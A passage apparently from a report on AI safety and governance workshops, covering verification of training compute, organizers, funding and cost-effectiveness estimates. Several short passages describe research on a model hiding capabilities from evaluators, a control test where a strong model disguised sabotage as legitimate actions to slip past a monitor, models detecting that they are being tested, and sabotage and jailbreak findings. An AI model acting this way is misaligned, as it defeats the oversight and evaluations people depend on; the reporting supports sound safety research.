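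For the remaining stage, the output, Zaixi Zhang and three other organizers proposed watermarks for sequences that a model has designed. A watermark is a signal that people do not notice but a detection program can find. Several three-letter DNA sequences often encode the same amino acid, so a mark made only by choosing among them is lost when a cell makes the protein. The proposed marks pass from the DNA to the protein. This would help investigators trace a molecule to the model that designed it, but not if the designer used a model without watermarks.

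A talk by J. Braun and colleagues addressed how models can hide knowledge from tests. To find out what a model can do, evaluators may train it with rewards for correct answers on a test such as WMDP. This works only if the model sometimes answers correctly, because rewards cannot reinforce answers it never gives. A model that avoids giving correct answers can therefore hide its ability even from evaluators who retrain it.

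Neither ICML nor NeurIPS has a workshop with biosecurity in its title in 2026. An ICML workshop on generative and agentic AI for biology listed safety, governance and ethics last among its six topics. Other workshops still focus on a single harm, such as the Workshop on Child Safety in AI that NeurIPS will host in Atlanta.

### What technical governance means

Laws and agreements about AI often depend on facts that nobody yet knows how to check. In ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei defined technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support AI governance, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls.

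Checking a claim about a training run is a good example. Suppose a law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer claims to have stayed below that. An inspector can begin with

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed × seconds

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of full speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. With 100,000 chips, the total would just exceed it. The calculation is simple, but the inspector has to trust the developer's account of how many chips there were and what they were doing.

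Several papers from the second workshop are about verifying developers' claims. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six by its own researchers and their co-authors. In one, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a program that recognizes training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip. This would expose a developer who was training a model on chips it claimed were only answering customers' questions. A developer who knows how the program works may try to disguise the training, and Rahman and Tajdari also described how to build detectors for such attempts.

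Naci Cankaya won the best-paper award for work on a related check, in which an auditor reruns some of the facility's declared work and compares the results. Reruns may not match exactly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. If auditors accept approximate matches, a facility could hide a message in the small differences. Cankaya showed that most of the apparent randomness comes from how a developer has arranged its hardware and software. An auditor who knows the arrangement can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

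Neither check helps if the inspector does not know where the chips are. In another of the papers, Rahman simulated training spread over many sites, each too small for regulators to monitor. A developer could pass the 10²⁶ threshold this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. MIRI described the cost as unappealing but not prohibitive, and recommended chip tracking, limits on unregistered hardware and whistleblower programs. Aaron Scher compared more than 20 ways to verify limits on AI research and also favored protecting whistleblowers, because it is easy and requires no new technology.

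That recommendation supports a warning that a purely technical approach is unlikely to succeed. The warning appears in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, from interface, the European think tank where Soder works. Even an exact audit method is of little use to a government that has no right to enter the building it needs to inspect. MIRI wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. Its papers are largely about how to enforce one, and they leave open whether rival states would sign it.

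### Who came from government

Four government bodies were to take part in the first workshop, in Vancouver: the EU AI Office, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Soder, in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*). Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office gave a keynote outlining the office's plans for general-purpose models, which include a network of evaluators, a scientific panel and a call for bids on safety work (Sioli, in *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*).

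The organizers also combined lunch and posters with office hours, when participants could talk to officials. The session title in ICML's *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours* (2025) lists the UK institute, the EU office and "CAISI", an abbreviation that both the American and the Canadian body use. Such a session is more useful to a regulator than another talk, because researchers can learn from officials that a proposed audit is illegal or that nobody has the staff to carry it out. TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025) reports that 225 people attended the party afterwards, which was also open to people who had not attended the workshop.

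Two of the organizers, Soder and Swaroop, had presented work at the agents workshop seven months earlier. In a talk in Vancouver, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues presented data they had collected on 500 AI supercomputers. They found that the performance of the leading ones doubled about every nine months. Regulators need such data to identify sites that could host a very large training run.

ICML held the workshop again in Seoul in 2026. Kevin Wei, who had a paper at the first edition, joined Soder as an organizer, and they argued that the field still lacked a regular venue. Two MIRI researchers had helped organize the first reliability workshop in 2016, when one of MIRI's main concerns was how to specify an AI system's goals. In 2026, MIRI had papers at ICML on how governments could restrain AI developers.

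### What an author had to show

The general workshops required little beyond a relevant subject. The organizers of Next Generation of AI Safety (ICML, 2024) asked for new safety techniques in areas such as content moderation and model training. The organizers of AI4GOOD (ICML, 2026) told authors who were unsure whether their paper fitted to "just submit". The following table applies several calls to one invented paper about a filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful replies.

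| Workshop | What the paper would need in addition |
|---|---|
| Next Generation of AI Safety | Nothing |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | Nothing |
| Agents in the Wild | A version for systems that act, such as one that blocks a harmful purchase |
| Failure Modes in Agentic AI | A failure of an agent that others can reproduce, and evidence that the filter fixes it |
| Biosecurity Safeguards | Evidence about biological misuse |
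| Technical AI Governance | A use in governance, such as a way for a regulator to confirm that the developer has switched the filter on |

The governance workshop had the clearest rule on scope. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), a survey led by Reuel and Bucknall, includes work that makes a system safer or more robust only if it supports governance. A better filter, for example, would not qualify by itself. The rule is sensible because the field has to distinguish itself from the rest of safety research, and it requires authors to say who will use their result.

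Failure Modes in Agentic AI set the highest standard of evidence but did not require a failure to cause any particular amount of harm. A paper on an agent that confuses two dates would qualify as easily as one on an agent that evades its operators, and might be easier to write because the failure is simple to reproduce. Agents in the Wild restricted which systems papers could cover more than which problems. A paper on agent infrastructure fit its topics even if the work did not improve safety, so its 235 submissions are not a count of safety papers.

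The workshops accepted some papers outside the topics in their calls. Schaeffer's paper on images was at the agents workshop, and the biosecurity workshop accepted a general defense against malicious instructions in prompts. Similar research also appeared at workshops with different themes. Felix Hofstätter co-wrote three papers for the agents workshop, including both of those on sandbagging, and another for the first governance workshop. That governance workshop also accepted a paper by Chhavi Yadav, Dan Boneh and two colleagues, less than three months after Yadav's talk on zero-knowledge proofs at Building Trust. Such proofs are relevant to both trust and governance because a bank's customers and its regulator may both want evidence that it used the model it claims to have used.

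## Who organized and paid for the workshops, and what they changed

Organizers moved between workshops much as authors did. Jacob Steinhardt helped run eight between 2016 and 2022, more than anyone else. Dawn Song helped run six over the longest period of any organizer, from the 2017 security workshop to Agents in the Wild in 2026.

| Organizer | Workshops |
|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Reliable Machine Learning (three, 2016–2017), Aligned AI (2017), security (2017, 2018), Debugging Machine Learning Models (2019), ML Safety (2022) |
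| Dawn Song | Security (2017), Security and Safety (2021), ML Safety (2022), agents (2024, 2026), Bidirectional Alignment (2025) |
| Adrian Weller | Reliable Machine Learning (three, 2016–2017), Safe Machine Learning (2019) |
| Bo Li | Security (2017), Security and Safety (2021), red teaming (2024), agents (2024) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Reliable Machine Learning (2016, 2017), Aligned AI (2017) |
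| Nicolas Papernot | Security (2017, 2018), Towards Trustworthy ML (2020) |
| Fazl Barez | Mechanistic interpretability (2024, 2025), Technical AI Governance (2025) |
| Victoria Krakovna | Safe Machine Learning (2019), ML Safety (2022) |
| David Krueger | Aligned AI (2017), SoLaR (2023) |

Eleven people organized the four workshops on reliability and alignment in 2016 and 2017. Of these, only Krueger (SoLaR) and Anca Dragan (the second workshop on models of human feedback) are listed as organizers of the main safety workshops after 2022. Others stayed involved in ways that take less time, with Duvenaud and Hadfield-Menell giving talks and Milli and Steinhardt co-writing papers. Song and Li, who came from security, kept organizing workshops and moved on to language models and agents. The workshops on agents therefore have closer ties to the early security workshops than to Aligned AI, at least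 through their organizers.

### Universities, companies and nonprofits

Four of the six organizers of the first workshop worked at universities and two at MIRI. Steinhardt listed five organizers for the Barcelona workshop, all at universities. Company researchers became prominent in 2019, when DeepMind employed half of the organizers of Safe Machine Learning. Five of the seven organizers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) were university researchers, but one of the five was also a visiting researcher at Google. Another organizer, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

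These counts understate what nonprofits did. MIRI contributed two people to a joint effort in 2016, while the Center for AI Safety ran the 2024 workshop on agents itself. The center also gave safety researchers free use of a computing cluster, which had about 200 users on 63 projects by November 2023, according to its *AISN #28* (2023). Of the laboratories that answered the center's survey, 70% said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. The center also helped organize socials on ML safety at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, and roughly 300 researchers came to each.

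A student could meet collaborators at a social, run experiments on the cluster and submit the results to a workshop, all with one organization's help. This made it easier to enter the field, but it also gave the organization unusual influence over what newcomers worked on, especially since its director had co-written the agenda that the 2022 workshop based its headings on.

### Who paid

In his call for the Barcelona workshop, Steinhardt thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, without giving amounts. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre are in Cambridge, where Weller worked.

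Open Philanthropy published its later grants. For the 2017 security workshop, Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists $2,539. Open Philanthropy lists $6,771 and notes that it updated the amount in June 2020, so the larger figure is probably the final one. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) and *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025) record two grants for the same workshop on technical AI governance.

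| Event | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | not stated | not stated | Steinhardt |
| Machine Learning and Computer Security, NIPS 2017 | Stanford University | $6,771 | Open Philanthropy |
| Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 | ICLR | $3,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR 2021 | ICLR | $3,000 | Open Philanthropy |
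| Two-day alignment workshop before NeurIPS 2023 | FAR.AI | $166,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| Technical AI Governance, ICML 2025 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $56,915 | Good Ventures |
| Technical AI Governance, ICML 2025 | ICML | $12,545 | Good Ventures |

The five grants of known size for workshops inside the conferences add up to $82,731, and the governance workshop received 84% of that. It aimed to bring machine learning researchers together with policy experts, who would not normally travel to ICML, so travel may explain part of the cost. The grant for FAR.AI's meeting was twice as large as those five combined, but a separate two-day event has to pay for its own venue. These figures cover only the grants that one funder published. Employers also paid indirectly, through the organizers' salaries.

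The small early grants all came from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI, but the workshops they supported were mostly about attacks on existing models and defenses against them. The $3,500 grant in 2020, for example, paid for best-paper awards at a workshop where most papers were on those subjects. The foundation either considered such work useful for long-term safety or wanted to encourage contact between security and safety researchers. The description of the 2021 grant supports the second explanation, since it mentions bringing together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety.

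The funder of the $100,000 in prizes at the 2022 ML Safety workshop is less clear, because the organizers' announcement didn't name one. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. Those prizes may have been only for the conference's separate competition program, in which teams compete on a set task. The center later assessed the workshop as one of its own programs, so the workshop's prize money may have passed through the center, but this doesn't show that the money came from this grant.

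### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, which received the $166,500, is a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote the paper on beating the Go program KataGo. FAR.AI holds most of its Alignment Workshops in the days before a large conference, when many of the people it hopes to attract are about to be in the same city. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, the San Francisco Bay Area and Singapore as earlier locations. The New Orleans meeting took place around NeurIPS 2023, the Vienna meeting around ICML 2024 and the San Diego meeting around NeurIPS 2025. The Bay Area meeting, held in Santa Cruz in October 2024, drew 160 people, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Over 300 people attended the San Diego meeting.

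An open workshop depends on what people submit. Anyone could submit a four-page paper to the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, reviewers did not know who had written it, and anyone with a ticket to the ICML workshops could attend. For an Alignment Workshop, people express interest and FAR.AI decides whom to invite. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) lists a program committee with one member each from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI, Oxford and the University of Texas at Austin. The division between open and invited events is not strict, because the interpretability workshop also had an evening social for invited guests.

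By inviting speakers, organizers can devote a program to subjects that draw few paper submissions. Few of the posters at Safe Generative AI had dealt with deception and reward hacking, but these subjects took up much of the first day in San Diego, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute described a test of AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. One team used a strong model that tried to slip harmful actions into ordinary programming work, and another team improved a weaker model that monitored it. After three rounds, 6% of the attacks still succeeded when the monitor could flag at most 1% of harmless work. The strong model had learned to present attacks as legitimate actions, such as making a security backup. A monitor could catch more attacks by flagging more work,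 but people would have to check many more false alarms.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, spoke about models that detect when they are being tested. The measured rate of detection was 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Training a model not to mention being tested would lower the measured rate, but the model might still detect the tests, so he saw no clear solution.

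Invited speakers can also describe work inside companies and governments. Sam Bowman said Anthropic had spent six months on a report about whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work. The report drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Xander Davies of the UK institute said his team could still jailbreak every system it tested, but the time needed for some companies' models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. An academic reviewer would have had trouble checking either account, but both can help researchers choose their next project.

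The disadvantage is that a committee mostly invites people it has heard of. AE Studio, which won a prize at a 2022 workshop, got in through an open call, and a committee might not have invited it. At least ten people on the San Diego program, including Song, Li, Nanda, Bowman and Yoshua Bengio, had organized open workshops. The meetings therefore do more to strengthen an existing network than to add people to it.

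Meetings like the one in Vienna may still lead to open workshops. Ben Bucknall gave a talk there on open problems in technical AI governance, and Robert Trager was on the program committee. A year later, both were among the eight organizers of the first Technical AI Governance workshop at ICML. They were already working on the subject, so the Vienna meeting may have made little difference, but it gave them an early audience.

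### An estimate of what the 2022 workshop achieved

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) is a rare attempt to quantify a workshop's effect. Field-building means getting more people to do useful research on a subject. The paper uses cost-effectiveness models built for the Center for AI Safety to evaluate the ML Safety workshop, the ML Safety social and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden backdoors in AI models.

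Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The expected number for each participant is

QARYs = researcher type × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a program is the number of QARYs with the program minus the number without it, added up over all participants. Suppose a program costs $100,000 and reaches 100 scientists whose research had nothing to do with safety. If the relevance of their work rises from 0 to 0.01 and stays there for 60 years, each contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The program then yields 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

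This example leaves out several adjustments. The model counts a professor as ten research scientists, and an engineer or a current PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. It values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today. This discount assumes that people who enter a young field early influence everyone who follows. At that rate, 60 equal years are worth about as much as five years now. Adjustments for productivity and the chance of leaving the field reduce the total further. Together with discounting, they cut the workshop's estimate from 5,200 QARYs to 360.

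| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year's funding for a very able scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years' funding for a very able PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

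On these figures, workshops are much better value than hiring people, mainly because a participant costs about $200. The workshop's budget included $100,000 for prizes and $520 for the online event itself. But the table suggests that the prizes were too large. The last $75,000 of prize money produced 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, roughly a fifth of the rate for the cheaper workshop.

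The comparison depends on an estimate of how much a workshop changes people's later research, which nobody measured. The analysts asked practitioners what they thought participants worked on and how the program might have affected it, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They settled on a lasting increase in relevance of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. An increase of 0.05 would add 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 QARYs for a professor who stayed in research and kept up the same pace, so about 144 such professors would account for the workshop's whole benefit.

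At $200 per participant, $110,000 covers about 550 participants, so the average participant would have to contribute 0.65 QARYs. That is almost eight months of full-time research on something as relevant as adversarial robustness, as a result of submitting a paper or watching at least one complete talk online. This may happen to a few people who change subject entirely, but it is hard to believe as an average without evidence.

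The analysts said that their method of estimating relevance was not robust, and that two plausible views on relevance could change the final result more than a thousandfold. They meant the models to inform funding decisions, not to settle them. They also didn't assume that authors did more relevant work than usual while preparing their submissions, so any benefit had to come afterwards, for example because the prize for discussing existential risk had made some authors think about the subject. The estimate is most useful as a list of what one would need to know to judge the workshop's effect. It is poor evidence that the workshop worked, especially because the organization it was made for had an interest in the answer.

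### What became of the papers

Another way to look for an effect is to follow a fixed set of papers. The five long-term papers from Safe Machine Learning in 2019, the known prizewinners of 2022 and the five papers honored in Vienna in 2024 make a reasonable sample, though it favors papers that someone had already singled out.

The 2019 papers circulated mostly within the alignment community. Krueger and colleagues released a revised version of their paper the following year. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna noted that the *Alignment Newsletter* had summarized Kosoy's paper and Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets. The newsletter's readers were already interested in alignment, so these summaries are little evidence that the workshop reached anyone new.

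The KataGo paper, which very probably won a prize in 2022, appeared in the main track of ICML 2023, and a 2024 study of how to defend Go programs built on it. The ICML deadline was about seven weeks after the workshop, so there was time to revise the paper using comments made there. AE Studio's paper had a more practical influence because it named two attacks, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, that developers of language model products still have to deal with.

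Four of the five Vienna papers were accepted to a main conference track within a year. NeurIPS 2024 accepted *InversionView*, the tests of published circuits by Shi and colleagues, and the study of board-game models by Karvonen and colleagues. ICLR 2025 accepted the first-prize paper on the geometry of concepts. The NeurIPS deadline was May 22, a week before the workshop's, so the three NeurIPS papers had been submitted to the conference before the workshop's organizers read them. The workshop welcomed papers under review elsewhere. Comments in Vienna may have improved the final versions, but the workshop didn't cause the publications.

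Citations have the same problem. The poster by Kevin Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 small completes a sentence is not among the known prizewinners of 2022, but it became a standard example, and the organizers of the Vienna workshop cited it in their call. Wang and colleagues also published the work at ICLR 2023, and most people who cite it have probably read that version.

A workshop can still draw attention to a paper early. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, an episode of a weekly newsletter, summarized 15 papers from the 2022 workshop before the first talk, since the papers were already public. But the newsletter's readers were again people who followed the field.

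### Light review, self-selection and growth

The Vienna prizes suggest that workshop reviewing can identify good work, even though it is quick and lenient, which is usually critics' first complaint about workshop papers. NeurIPS accepted 3,540 of 13,300 submissions in 2023, or 27% (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). If prize papers were no better than average submissions and each had one chance at that rate, the chance of at least four of five being accepted would be about 2%. The real probability is higher because authors rejected by one conference can try the next, and five papers are a very small sample. The prizes also provide no evidence about the other 88 accepted papers, which readers should still treat as unchecked.

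Self-selection makes it hard to show that workshops change what people work on. Authors who submit to a safety workshop are already interested in safety, or at least have a paper that fits. CSER wrote that the 2016 workshop encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety, but CSER had helped pay for the workshop. Most of the 29 papers were also on engineering or robustness problems that their authors might have studied anyway.

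The careers of some participants are more suggestive of the workshops' influence. Jonathan Uesato, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Wei each presented a paper at one workshop and later helped organize another. Fazl Barez had a paper at the 2022 workshop and then helped organize three others. These people did more for the field after their first workshop than before it, but ambitious researchers generally do more as their careers progress. Nobody has counted the authors who presented once and then returned to other work.

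*The case for AI safety capacity building work* relies on similar stories about people's careers and on arguments from first principles. One reader commented that in many of the stories, the decisive push came from a personal connection or direct encouragement, often at a workshop or another in-person event. This is plausible, and it would favor small meetings over large poster sessions. However, the comment does not distinguish one-day conference workshops from longer retreats and courses, and such stories seldom come from people who left the field.

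80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that the field barely existed before 2017 and that safety research now regularly appears at conferences such as NeurIPS, and concludes that field-building works. The change is real, but in those years language models also became good enough to cause obvious problems, companies hired safety teams, and governments set up institutes to test models. Any of these would have brought safety papers to NeurIPS even without workshops.

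The conferences also grew. NeurIPS had 1,429 main-track papers in 2019 and accepted 3,540 papers in 2023, about two and a half times as many, although the later total may include a separate datasets track. Safe Machine Learning had 35 papers in 2019, and the later ML Safety workshop had 133. If the number of safety papers had grown only as fast as NeurIPS, the 35 would have become about 87, so conference growth accounts for roughly half of the increase. The rest may reflect greater interest, more lenient selection or $100,000 in prizes.

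AIhub reported over 13,000 people at NeurIPS 2023 in New Orleans. About 300 people, or about 2% of attendees, came to the ML Safety social. That is a good turnout for a one-evening event on a specialized subject, but a small share of the conference.

Although Nanda considered the Vienna workshop a lagging indicator, he also called it a good chance for field-building in his post *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). The workshop could have both reflected interpretability's growth and added to it, but growth before and after July 2024 doesn't show how much the workshop added.

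A better test would compare participants' publications before and after a program with those of similar researchers who did not take part, as the cost-effectiveness analysts recommended. Authors whose papers a workshop narrowly rejected would be a good comparison group, since they had the same interest and nearly the same quality of work. Suppose 20% of the rejected authors publish another safety paper within two years, and 25% of the accepted ones do. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,100 authors in each group, which probably means combining several workshops. The same approach would work for whole workshops. ICML's chairs had to turn down some proposals for 2026 that they thought excellent, so someone could compare how much research followed on the subjects of narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected proposals.
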